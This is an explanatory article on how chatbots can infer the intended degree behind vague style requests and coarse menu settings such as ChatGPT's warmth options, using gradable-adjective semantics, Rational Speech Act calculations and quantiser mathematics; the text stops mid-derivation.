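# How AI models should interpret coarse style settings and vague intensity words

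## What a style setting or a vague adjective leaves open

People can change how an AI chatbot writes by picking a style setting from a menu or by asking in ordinary words. Either way, the request gives a direction (warmer, shorter, more formal) but not an amount, so the model has to infer how far to go. Linguists and philosophers have long studied the same problem, with "tall" and "bald" as their standard examples. It became a practical question for a mass product in December 2025, when OpenAI added warmth and enthusiasm settings to ChatGPT, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025).

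One user opens ChatGPT's personalization menu, where warmth can be set to More, Default or Less, and chooses More. Another drafts an email to a landlord, "Hey Sam, the heating's out again. Can you get someone round this week?", and asks a chatbot to "make this a bit more formal". The chatbot could return "Hi Sam, the heating has stopped working again. Could you send someone this week?" or "Dear Mr. Reyes, I am writing to report a further failure of the heating system and would be grateful for your attention at your earliest convenience." Both versions are more formal than the draft, but the second leaves out the request for someone to come this week.

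### Five open questions

Each request leaves open which features of the writing should change, by how much, from what starting point, in which parts of the output, and for how long.

Warmth and formality are bundles of features, and nobody has fixed which features belong to either. OpenAI's help page for these settings, *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026), describes More warmth as sounding "more sincere and kind, with a friendly tone" and illustrates More and Less with sample replies about preparing for a job interview. The More sample opens with encouragement ("You've got this") and addresses the reader directly. The Less sample begins "Preparation should include company research" and stays impersonal. It is less warm but also much more formal, although a user who asked for less warmth never mentioned formality.

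Researchers measure formality by different features. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how context changes the behaviour of language models, lists six: words of Latin origin, long words, nominalizations (verbs turned into nouns, as "fail" becomes "failure"), the passive voice, attributions such as "according to", and an absence of contractions. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), a paper on rewriting sentences to be more or less formal, tells its models that a sentence is formal if it contains hedging phrases, nominalizations or the passive voice, and informal if it contains slang, emojis, non-standard spelling or similar features. The two lists of formal features share only nominalizations and the passive. Under the second definition, a plain, correct sentence with no hedges is neither formal nor informal. A user who types "more formal" could want slang removed or hedges added.

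The amount of stylistic change has no natural unit. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when language models revised personal narratives, contractions fell by 31 percent and average word length rose by 8.5 percent. Relative to the spread in the data, the change in word length was about three times as large as the change in contractions (standardized effects of 1.50 and 0.48), even though its percentage was smaller. So even a user who named the features and gave a percentage would not have settled how much more formal the text should feel.

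The starting point seems clear for the email writer, who has supplied a draft. It is harder to identify for the ChatGPT user who chooses More, because even if that means "more than the default", a model's default is not neutral. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that models given a neutral context wrote more formally than a neutral register would require, and that they used five to ten times as many contractions in contexts such as a vlog or Reddit. OpenAI's settings also work alongside the user's chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories. A user who has already asked for a friendly personality may choose More to get extra warmth, or may be describing the same friendliness twice.

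The setting also leaves open where the change applies. Suppose the user who chose More for warmth asks for a letter of complaint to a bank. "More" doesn't specify whether the reply to the user, the letter, or both should be warmer. OpenAI's descriptions of its settings distinguish between kinds of reply for emojis but not for warmth. For emojis, Less means using them sparingly in chatty replies and not at all in informational ones.

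How long the instruction lasts, however, is clearer for the ChatGPT user than for the email writer. OpenAI states that a setting applies to the current chat and to new ones, so the same setting covers a bereavement and a question about train times, even though they may call for different styles. The email writer has no similar rule to go by. If the landlord replies and the email writer asks for help with the next message, the earlier request may or may not still apply.

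Users could spell all this out, but *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests that this may help less than expected. The researchers wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of the prompts, and checked the outputs against the full list. The models often met unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and those guesses were more likely to get worse when a developer updated the model. Stating every requirement in a single prompt lowered performance because the models of the time followed long, complex instructions poorly. Newer models may follow such prompts better, but few people would want to write them.

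### Thresholds and comparison classes

"Formal", "warm", "short" and "blunt" are gradable adjectives, which apply to a greater or lesser degree and can take degree modifiers such as "slightly" and "very". *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020) adopts the standard account, on which "tall" means "taller than *t*", where *t* is the threshold above which the adjective counts as true. The speaker and the listener are typically both uncertain where *t* lies. Similarly, "formal" means "more formal than *t*", for some unstated *t*.

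The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on vagueness contrasts "tall" with "taller than 173 cm". A listener can use the measurement to rule out every height below 173 cm. "Tall" has an open threshold, so it makes greater heights more likely without ruling out any height. Similarly, a request for a formal email makes stiff emails more likely without ruling out any email.

The threshold also depends on the comparison class, the set of things against which someone judges the degree. A formal text message has a greeting and full stops, but it is less formal than a formal letter and probably less formal than most informal letters. The same noun can also be judged against different classes. In an example from *The Language of Generalization* (2016), a "short" basketball player is short for a basketball player, while a "tall" one is tall for a person. Listeners infer the class from what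 they know, in this case that basketball players tend to be taller than most people. The email to the landlord belongs to several classes, including emails from tenants, business correspondence and everything this user has sent, and each class sets a different threshold for "formal".

For some gradable adjectives, the threshold is at the end of the scale, so the comparison class hardly matters. A floor is wet if there is any water on it, and a glass is full when it can hold no more. A few style instructions work the same way. "No emojis" and "free of typos" specify an endpoint, and a model can check whether it has reached it. Warmth and formality have no endpoint, or at least none that a user would want to reach.

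### Why "more formal" can still be informal

The email writer asked for a *more* formal email. "More formal" requires only that the result be more formal than the starting point, whereas "formal" requires a threshold for what counts as formal. "Hi Sam, the heating has stopped working again" therefore fully meets the request, even though it is still an informal email.

Colour is a good example because colours have coordinates. Winn and Muresan (2018), in *'Lighter' Can Still Be Dark*, point out that "lighter" doesn't identify a colour unless the listener has a reference. Something lighter than deep navy is much closer to navy than to sky blue. They assembled 415 combinations of a reference colour, a comparative and a target colour (blue, "lighter", light blue). They trained a small neural network on 271 of these to take the reference colour and comparative and return a direction of change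 in the space of red, green and blue values, and kept the rest for testing. The direction depended on the starting colour, so "darker" pointed in different directions for teals and pinks. When the training data had included both the reference colour's name and the comparative, the network's answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 to the correct direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The average fell to 0.40 when the training data had included the comparative but not the colour's name.

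Writing has no agreed coordinates, so the lesson applies only by analogy, but the analogy seems sound. Making a text message more formal mostly means adding a greeting and some punctuation. A business letter already has the punctuation, so making it more formal requires a different change, perhaps replacing first names with titles.

The choice of a comparative may also hint at how far the output should move. Winn and Muresan cite an experiment by Monroe and colleagues in which people described one colour so that a partner could pick it out from others. Speakers almost always used comparatives when the target closely resembled another colour on display. Someone who types "more formal" rather than "formal" may likewise want a result close to the current text. This is weak evidence for style requests, because the speakers were identifying a colour, not asking someone to change one. The email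 writer also added "a bit", which is a clearer sign that they want a small change.

A model that reads "more formal" as "formal" will go too far, for example by turning a text message into a letter. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, tested a related confusion with 4,304 short logic problems in Japanese. One type gave the premise "Taro is heavier than Hanako" and asked whether it follows that Taro is heavy. It does not, since both may be light. The models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, often answered that it does, possibly because the two sentences share so many words. Showing the models one solved example of the same type corrected many of the errors. The tests date from May and June 2025, several generations of models ago, and judging an inference is a different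 task from editing an email.

### Vagueness is not ambiguity

A good definition of "formal" could settle which meaning is intended, but not how formal the writing should be. A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, and vague when it has no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of a word that is ambiguous without being vague, and "bald" as one that seems vague without being ambiguous. Style words can be both. A philosophy student who asks for a "more formal" version of an argument might want stiffer prose, or might want numbered premises and logical symbols. One question clears up that ambiguity, but the answer "stiffer prose" still leaves open how stiff the prose should be.

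The same encyclopedia's entry on *Vagueness* makes the point with "tall". Narrowing the word to "tall for an eighteenth century French man" fixes the comparison class, but some Frenchmen of that century are still neither clearly tall nor clearly not. The entry adds that speakers have less authority over a vague word than over an ambiguous one. A speaker can announce that by "child" they meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but they cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A user can, however, replace the vague word with precise ones, such as "no contractions, and call him Mr. Reyes".

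Only some of the five open questions involve vagueness. The email writer left out how long the request should last, just as "I'm visiting one of my sisters" is clear but leaves out which sister. The writer could add this detail in a few words ("just for this email"). The amount is vague in the strict sense. So is the choice of features, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats as a further kind of vagueness. Words like "good" and "intelligent" leave open which qualities count and how to weigh them against each other. People also apply the same word differently. A sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old will disagree about who is old, and they may well disagree about which emails are stiff.

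### What the user wants and what the model can know

Vague requests can still be useful. Égré and colleagues compare two reports about a party, "around 70 people" and "between 60 and 80 people". If 87 people came, the second report was strictly false, but the first was not. A listener can also infer from "around 70" that numbers near 70 are more likely than numbers further away, which the range does not convey. The vague phrase can therefore be more informative when the speaker is unsure of the exact figure. Similarly, a user who could not name the right degree of formality but knows roughly where it lies can convey that by asking for "a bit more formal".

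The intended level is how much of a quality the user wants in the output. A model overshoots when it gives more than that and undershoots when it gives less. If the tenant is on friendly terms with Sam, "Dear Mr. Reyes" is an overshoot. Changing only "heating's" to "heating is" might be an undershoot.

Before it reads the request, a model has reason to think some levels of formality are more likely than others, because most people writing to a landlord want something between a text message and a court filing. These starting probabilities are the prior, and the probabilities after the model has taken the user's words into account are the posterior. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes listening as using what someone says to update prior beliefs, and the framework expresses this update as a calculation. "A bit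 more formal" should therefore lead to different results for an email and an affidavit, even if the model understands the phrase identically in both.

A user may not always have an exact level in mind. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, quoted in the Stanford entry on vagueness, attributed some uncertainty to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not to the listener's ignorance. A user who has never thought about how formal an email should be has at most a range in mind, and may discover a preference only after seeing a draft. A model that is very confident such a user wants one exact level has misread the user, even if that level is sensible.

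Errors can enter at each step between a style request and the finished text. The user sends a signal by choosing a setting or typing a phrase, and the model infers from it how probable each intended level is. It then chooses one level to aim for. This need not be the most likely one, because a condolence note that is too cold may do more harm than one that is slightly too warm. The text the model writes can miss the chosen level, since changing one feature tends to change others. If the user then replies "too stiff", that correction is a new signal, and its starting point is the draft the model has just written rather than the email about the heating.

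## How a listener works out the intended amount

Someone who types "make this more formal" could have typed "make this much more formal". Adding "much" would have been an easy way to request a big change, so leaving it out suggests that a moderate change is enough. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference in 1975. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they learn something from what the speaker could have said but didn't. Grice called something a speaker conveys this way, without stating it, an implicature.

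A scalar implicature depends on a weaker and a stronger word for the same quality. For example, "Some of the guests left" conveys that not all of them did. *Scalar diversity, negative strengthening, and adjectival semantics* (Salman and Almor, 2025) gives the example of "content", which can imply "not happy". "More formal" and "much more formal" are a similar pair, because any email that is much more formal than the draft is also more formal than it. When a user chooses the weaker phrase, a large change is less likely to be what they want, but still possible.

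The strength of this inference depends partly on the words. Some adjectives have been found to produce scalar implicatures far less often than others. Salman and Almor were commenting on an earlier paper of the same name, *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics*, which found that the implicature was rarer when the stronger word was an extreme one. A user who asks for a "blunt" review may never have considered asking for a "brutal" one. If so, choosing "blunt" is weak evidence that brutality would be unwelcome.

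### Three layers of reasoning

Grice's account gives the direction of the inference but no quantities. Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a family of probability models in which speaker and listener reason about each other's choices, adds the quantities. The basic version, which Scontras and colleagues set out in full, has three layers. A literal listener interprets words by their literal meaning, a speaker chooses words based on how that listener would interpret them, and a pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant from that choice.

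For a style request, let *s* be the increase in formality that the user wants and *u* the phrase that the user types. A phrase is "true" of an increase if an increase of that size would satisfy it. The literal listener starts from the prior, *P*(*s*), and discards every increase of which the phrase is false:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot T(u,s)$$

Here *T* is 1 if the phrase is true of the increase and 0 if it is false. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products are then rescaled to add up to 1.

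The speaker prefers phrases that would lead the literal listener to the right answer, and dislikes effort:

$$S(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\ln L_0(s \mid u) - C(u))\big)$$

The logarithm measures how informative the phrase is, and it rises with the probability that the literal listener, on hearing the phrase, would give to the increase the user has in mind. *C*(*u*) is the effort of using the phrase, such as typing another word. The rationality parameter, α, controls how reliably the speaker picks the best phrase. The speaker almost always picks it when α is high, and the choice gets closer to chance as α falls.

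The pragmatic listener combines the prior with the probability that the speaker would have chosen this phrase for each possible increase:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot S(u \mid s)$$

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula contains three of Grice's maxims, the rules he thought cooperative speakers follow. The speaker follows Quality by never using a false phrase, because such a phrase gives the right answer a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Informativeness corresponds to Quantity, and the penalty for extra words corresponds to Manner. A user who wants a small change therefore can't say "much more formal", while a user who wants a large change has a stronger reason to say it than to leave out the extra word.

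### "More formal" in four steps

Suppose that the formality of the email to the landlord can rise by one, two, three or four steps. One step might mean only writing out the contractions, while four would produce something a law firm might send. Smaller changes are more common, so the priors are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expected increase is 2.0 steps. The user can say "more formal", which is true of all four increases, or "much more formal", which is true only of three and four steps. The speaker's rationality is set to 1 and neither phrase carries a penalty, so the exponential and the logarithm cancel out. The speaker then chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the intended increase after hearing it.

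| Increase | Prior | Literal listener after "much more formal" | Probability that the speaker says "more formal" | Pragmatic listener after "more formal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 steps | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 steps | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 4 steps | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

"More formal" rules nothing out, so a literal listener who hears it keeps the prior. "Much more formal" leaves only three and four steps possible. Their priors are 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum of 0.3 gives 0.67 and 0.33.

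A user who wants one or two steps always says "more formal", because it is the only true phrase available. A user who wants three steps can truthfully say either "more formal" or "much more formal". A literal listener would give three steps a probability of 0.2 after hearing the first phrase and 0.67 after hearing the second. The user chooses between the phrases in proportion to these probabilities, and so says "more formal" with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.67), or 0.23. A user who wants four steps also says "more formal" with probability 0.23, because the listener's probabilities for four steps, 0.1 and 0.33, are in the same ratio.

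The pragmatic listener multiplies each prior by the probability of hearing "more formal". The products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.046 and 0.023. Dividing each by their total, 0.769, gives 0.52, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.03. The mean falls from 2.0 steps to 1.6, and the probability of a large change drops from 30 percent to 9 percent. If the user had typed "much more formal", the mean would have been 3.33 steps.

Now suppose that using "much" carries a penalty of ln 2, which halves its weight in the user's choice. The user who wants three steps compares 0.2 with 0.33 instead of 0.67, and says "more formal" with probability 0.375. The pragmatic listener then assigns probabilities of 0.49, 0.37, 0.09 and 0.05 to one, two, three and four steps, with a mean of about 1.69. When extra words are a nuisance, as they are on a phone, leaving out "much" is weaker evidence that the user wants a small change.

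### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 1.6 depends on cost and other assumptions, which the table below changes one at a time. A listener who ignored the alternatives altogether would stay at 2.0.

| Change to the example | Mean increase after "more formal" |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Rationality is 2 | 1.49 |
| The literal listener has no expectations about the amount | 1.67 |
| "Much" costs ln 2 | 1.69 |
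| "A bit more formal", true of one and two steps, is also available | 1.80 |
| "A bit more formal" is available and "much more formal" is not | 2.40 |

The last row matters most because it reverses the inference. If the only other phrase that comes to mind is "a bit more formal", a user who wanted a small change would often have used it, so plain "more formal" points to a larger change than expected. Grice's reasoning applies in both cases, but to a different list of things the user might have said.

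Scontras and colleagues report that RSA researchers have no settled method for drawing up that list. In an experiment, the available answers often fix it. In their introductory example, a speaker picks out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square with one word, chosen from the two colours and the two shapes. A chatbot user can type anything, but nobody weighs every possible phrase before typing, so some phrases should probably count for more than others. Scontras and colleagues suggest giving each phrase a salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind. Salience differs from the effort a phrase takes, because a more rational speaker tries harder to save effort but doesn't rely more heavily on whatever comes to mind first. *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* uses a weighting of this kind to model "more than" followed by a number, a phrase that, like "more formal", sets a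 lower limit but no upper one.

The prior can also outweigh the implicature. If the priors are reversed to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, as might suit a rough draft of an affidavit, "more formal" gives posterior probabilities of 0.17, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.28. The mean still falls from 3.0 to 2.6, but the probability of a large change is 49 percent, so a listener who has drawn the implicature should still take a large change seriously.

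Listeners don't always let their expectations override a speaker's words. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment by Degen and colleagues in which participants read that someone threw 15 marbles into a pool and that "some of the marbles sank". Marbles nearly always sink, but participants still concluded that some had not. Degen and colleagues explained this with a model in which a surprising statement leads listeners to suspect that the situation is unusual, perhaps that these marbles can float. Style requests seem to call for a similar response. If someone asks for a wedding toast to be "much more formal", an AI model should consider that the wedding may be unusual before it decides that the user can't have meant it.

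Users may also have aims besides being informative. Someone who feels awkward about criticising a draft may ask for it to be "a tiny bit less stiff" when they want a complete rewrite. RSA can represent this by giving the speaker a second goal, sparing the listener's feelings, whose weight the listener must infer. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, used a model that combines informativeness, politeness and the effort of producing an utterance to study how British and American speakers interpret "quite" and "very". How much a model should read into "a tiny bit" also depends on whether people are as polite to a chatbot as to a colleague.

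### Inferring the threshold as well

The example simply declared that "much" begins at three steps. In reality neither the user nor the model has a fixed threshold for it. Lassiter and Goodman (2017), in *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation*, dealt with this by having the pragmatic listener infer the threshold and the amount together. With θ for the threshold, the last of the three formulas becomes:

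$$L_1(s, \theta \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot P(\theta) \cdot S(u \mid s, \theta)$$

The listener starts by treating every threshold as equally likely, then asks which combinations of amount and threshold would have made the speaker choose this phrase. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with poles in a garden shop. If three quarters of the poles counted as "long", a customer would learn very little from the word. It would be very informative if only one pole in a hundred counted, but it would almost never apply. The listener therefore settles on thresholds in between and concludes that a "long" pole is well above average length.

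In the four-step example, suppose that "much" could begin at two, three or four steps with equal probability. A listener who hears "more formal" then assigns probabilities of 0.52, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.03 to one, two, three and four steps, with a mean of 1.68. The probability of three steps has more than doubled, from 0.06 to 0.14, because a user who wants three steps may not think of that as "much". "Much more formal" can now mean two steps, and its mean falls from 3.33 to 3.06. The original example had a sharp drop between two and three steps because it assumed that "much" has an exact meaning.

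Researchers disagree about which listener should infer the threshold. According to Scontras and colleagues, Goodman and Lassiter argued from simulations in 2015 that interpretations come out too weak if the literal listener does it. In the four-step example, moving the inference to the literal listener also weakens the interpretation, lowering the mean for "much more formal" from 3.06 to 2.79. *The Language of Generalization* nevertheless has the literal listener infer the threshold, and its predictions agreed very closely with human judgments. It dealt with general statements such as "robins lay eggs", which people accept, and "robins are female", which they reject, although each is true of about half of robins. The 2015 simulations hadn't included the kinds of prior that matter for such sentences, so Scontras and colleagues regard the question as open. For a style request, the choice of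 listener modestly affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Qing and Franke questioned whether listeners work out thresholds from scratch. In their 2014 model, which Xiang and colleagues also tested, a community settles over time on thresholds that make communication succeed, and speakers already know them when they talk. If that is right, listeners would learn the threshold for "formal" partly from how people use the word.

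Xiang and colleagues compared both models with human judgments. They made 48 sets of five pictures, such as five candles of increasing height. One group of 97 people chose the most likely object in each set, which supplied the priors. A second group of 116 judged which objects a sentence such as "It is tall" described. A third group of 135 read that a speaker had seen, say, a tall candle, and guessed which of the five it was. Both models predicted the guesses better than they predicted the judgments of what counts as tall, mainly because they misplaced the thresholds. This is fairly good news for style requests, since an AI model has to guess the level a user has in mind and rarely has to judge whether a text counts as formal.

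When the researchers instead measured priors by asking people to rate every object with a slider, the priors came out almost flat. This exposed a weakness in a method that derives everything from the prior, because researchers must decide which measurement to trust. No theory supplies the cost or rationality parameter either, so they choose values that fit the data. The difficulty is greater with warmth or formality, which can't be measured the way a candle's height can.

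### Why "extremely" is stronger than "very"

Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, proposed that the effort of producing a word explains much of the difference between degree modifiers such as "very" and "phenomenally". In their model, these words add nothing to the literal meaning. "Very expensive" and "phenomenally expensive" both mean "above some threshold", and the listener infers a separate threshold for each phrase. The listener assumes that a speaker who uses a long or rare word has a reason for the extra effort, and so infers a more extreme price. Linguists call this inference from an unusual form to an unusual meaning an M-implicature. In simulations, the inferred price rose roughly linearly with the effort assigned to the word.

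To test this, they collected 40 intensifiers, from "very", which appears about 293 million times in a large collection of web text, to "surpassingly", which appears about 11,000 times. Twenty-nine participants estimated the price of a laptop, a watch and a coffee maker after reading descriptions such as "exceedingly expensive". Longer and rarer words produced higher estimates. After conversion from the analysis's logarithmic scale, estimates were about 9 percent higher for each additional syllable and about 5.5 percent higher for a word 2.7 times as rare. The two effects also reinforced each other.

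The pattern was reliable, but length and rarity explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in the estimates. Most of the variation came from differences between the participants and between the objects. In a second experiment, 27 participants ranked phrases by strength, ten at a time, for the adjectives "old", "expensive", "beautiful" and "tall". Length and rarity explained 18 percent of the variation in those rankings. Since the pattern held for all four adjectives, it may well extend to "warm" and "formal".

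Neither experiment shows that an intensifier's length or rarity makes its meaning stronger. Bennett and Goodman point out that strong intensifiers may be rare because extreme things are uncommon, so people seldom need words for them. Length is harder to explain this way. They also admit that they deliberately overstated their claim, and that some intensifiers probably do have meanings of their own. That seems likely given where the words come from. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* notes that intensifiers usually begin as ordinary words, as "terribly" did.

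Greater effort doesn't signal greater intensity with words like "a bit". "A bit more formal" takes more effort to type than "more formal" but means a smaller change. This doesn't contradict Bennett and Goodman's results, because they studied only words that strengthen an adjective. But a model has to know what "slightly", "somewhat" and "a touch" mean, because it can't use their length as a guide. Length and rarity are more useful for interpreting an unfamiliar intensifier. Someone who asks for an email to be "colossally more formal" probably wants a bigger change than someone who asks for it to be "very much more formal", but may also be joking.

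### Exaggerated requests

A user who uploads a photo and types "roast me into oblivion" is exaggerating. Basic RSA can't interpret the request because it assumes speakers never say anything false. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, extended the framework to cover exaggeration. In their model, a speaker may want to convey either a fact or an attitude, and the listener infers which.

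Their examples were prices. A friend says that an electric kettle cost 10,000 dollars. A literal listener would believe the price and conclude that the friend thinks it was too expensive, as nearly anyone who paid that much would. The statement therefore conveys annoyance well, even though the price is wrong. The pragmatic listener knows that kettles don't cost 10,000 dollars and infers that the friend wanted to express annoyance. This listener concludes that the kettle probably cost more than the friend wanted to pay, but far less than 10,000 dollars.

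Kao and colleagues measured people's expectations about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops, and about how likely a buyer would be to find each price too high. With these measurements as input, the model's interpretations correlated at 0.968 with those of participants who read statements such as "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars." When the researchers removed the speaker's alternative goals, the model interpreted every exaggeration literally. When they replaced the measured prices with a flat prior, it no longer distinguished between 1,000 dollars as an exaggeration for a kettle and as a normal price for a laptop.

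In a second experiment, participants knew the true price and judged whether the buyer thought it was too high. They were more likely to say yes if the buyer had exaggerated than if the buyer had stated the same price accurately. The model's correlation with the participants' judgments was lower in this experiment (0.775), partly because those judgments were noisier.

"Into oblivion" probably works in a similar way. It shows that the user is eager and doesn't want to be spared, and it makes a mild roast less likely to be what they want. It doesn't ask for the cruellest text the model can write, just as the friend didn't mean that the kettle literally cost 10,000 dollars. How harsh a roast the user wants depends on the prior, which here is what roasts are usually like. The analogy is limited because Kao and colleagues studied statements about past purchases. The kettle had a real price that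 the listener could get right or wrong, but the user may have no exact level of harshness in mind.

The same model explains why people read round numbers loosely and precise ones exactly. "It took 30 minutes" means about half an hour, but "it took 32 minutes" means 32. A precise number takes more effort to say, so a speaker who uses one presumably cares about the exact value. A user who asks for a 200-word summary will probably accept 190 words, while one who asks for 203 may be filling in a form with a word limit.

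### Users who are unsure how much they want

The calculations so far assume that the user knows the intended level exactly. RSA can drop that assumption by having the speaker average each phrase's informativeness over all the levels they consider possible. The speaker can then use only phrases that are true at every one of those levels. If "much" begins at three steps, a user torn between two steps and three can't say "much more formal" and says "more formal" instead. The listener can't tell whether that user is undecided or has settled on a small change.

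The implicature should therefore be weaker when the speaker may be unsure, and an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller, described by Scontras and colleagues, supports this. "John ate some of the pizza" suggests that John left some if the speaker has looked in the box, but much less strongly if the speaker has seen only a plate of crumbs. In the four-step example, if half of all users would say "more formal" whatever amount turned out to suit them, the mean rises from 1.6 to about 1.83, more than halfway back to the 2.0 estimated before the request.

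Égré and colleagues argue that the standard treatment of vague words also goes wrong when speakers are uncertain. Suppose two guests at a party are both certain that between 40 and 100 people came. One thinks the number was probably close to 70, and the other has no idea where in the range it falls. Only the first would naturally say "around 70". Yet Égré and colleagues prove that in the lexical uncertainty model, which is closely related to Lassiter and Goodman's, the choice of phrase depends only on which numbers a speaker considers possible, not on how likely each one seems. The model therefore predicts that both guests would say the same thing.

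Égré and colleagues instead treat "around 70" as an interval centred on 70 whose width the listener doesn't know. Suppose the interval could extend zero, one or two people to either side, with equal probability. Then 70 lies inside all three possible intervals, 69 and 71 lie inside two, and 68 and 72 lie inside one. A listener with no other expectations should therefore give 70 the highest probability. They present this peak mainly as an intuition, and call it a subtle one, so it has less evidence behind it than the findings of the price experiments.

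The two treatments suit different style requests. A threshold fits "more formal" and "much more formal", which give a direction and a minimum. The account of "around" is a better fit for "about as formal as my last email", which gives a target. The email's level is the best guess, and levels slightly above or below it are nearly as good. "A bit more formal" seems to fall between the two, since it gives a direction but also suggests a level close to the original draft's.

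## What choosing from a short menu tells the model

A user who types a request can write "a bit", "much" or neither, so a model learns something from the words the user didn't choose. A menu removes most of those words. Suppose a chatbot's formality menu has only one option for an increase, "More", and its users want the same increases as in the four-step example. If they are equally likely to click More whatever increase they want, the probabilities of one, two, three and four steps stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 2.0. The mean after the typed phrase "more formal" was 1.6, so a model that treats the click like the phrase will increase formality too little for the average user who clicks.

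*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to interpret signals like this one. It treats anything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options, which can include doing nothing. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot learns that this person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. For spoken instructions, the method is equivalent to RSA. The paper's main warning is that the robot usually has to guess which options the person considered. A menu solves only part of this problem. Its options are on the screen, but a user who clicks More has also chosen to open the menu, and to click rather than type an instruction.

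### Who clicks and who doesn't

Someone who would like slightly more formal replies may not bother with a menu. Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose an option with a probability that rises exponentially with how well it suits them. If More adds *m* steps, and an option suits a user less the further it lands from the *s* steps they want, the probability of a click is:

$$P(\text{click} \mid s) = \frac{e^{-(s-m)^2}}{e^{-(s-m)^2} + e^{-s^2}}$$

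If More adds two steps, a user who wants one step is equally far from More and from no change, and clicks half the time. Users who want two, three or four steps click at least 98 percent of the time. If we round that up to 100 percent, the weights for one to four steps among users who click are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing these by their total of 0.8 raises the mean to 2.25 steps.

Custom instructions, however, can lower the mean. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions in their own words, and those who want a drastic change may prefer this to clicking. Jeon and colleagues call the decision between ways of giving feedback a "meta-choice", which is itself informative. If half of the users who want three or four steps write an instruction instead of clicking, the mean among those who click falls to 1.76.

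| Who clicks "More" | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wants an increase | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| All but half of those who want one step | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.25 |
| All but half of those who want three or four | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.76 |
| Both groups shrink by half | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 2.00 |

In the last row the two effects happen to cancel. The fractions are invented, but they show that the right response to a click depends on who is clicking, which the model can't learn from the menu itself.

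A user who leaves a setting at Default reveals even less. Suppose 40 of every 100 users would like warmer replies and the other 60 are content. If everyone knew about the menu and used it, all the users at Default would be content. But if only a quarter of the 40 find the menu, ten click More and 90 stay at Default. A third of those 90 would still like warmer replies.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one, and a watching robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The researchers also simulated a person crossing a grid that contained lava. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava. A robot that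 assumed the person had considered and rejected that path badly misjudged what the person valued. But when the researchers chose the options at random, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tested. Still, a model that takes Default as a vote for its current style is making the same mistake as the robot watching the shopper.

### A menu as a rounding rule

A three-option menu works like a quantiser, a device that rounds a continuous quantity to one of a few values, much as a number is rounded to the nearest integer (Northeastern University course notes, 2006). In *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, Max (1960) worked out how to design the best quantisers for turning analogue signals into digital ones. The same mathematics can be used to work out how much choosing More should change the warmth of a reply.

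Let *s* now be the change in warmth that a user wants, positive for warmer and negative for cooler. Suppose *s* follows a standard normal distribution across users, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The options Less, Default and More change the warmth by −*r*, 0 and *r*. We want the *r* that minimizes the average squared difference between the change users want and the change they get. This measure treats overshoot and undershoot as equally bad.

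In the best menu, the cutoff *c* between Default and More lies halfway between 0 and *r*, because users pick the option closest to what they want. The value of *r* is the average change wanted by the users who click More, because that value minimizes the group's squared error. Purdue University's *ECE 438 lecture notes* (2016) write this average as a conditional mean, here the mean of *s* among users with *s* above *c*.

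The bell curve makes that mean easy to find. Write φ(*s*) for the height of the curve at *s*, and Φ(*c*) for the share of users below *c*. The slope of the curve at *s* is −*s*φ(*s*), so the integral of *s*φ(*s*) from *c* upwards is simply φ(*c*). Dividing by the share of users above *c* gives the mean of a truncated normal distribution:

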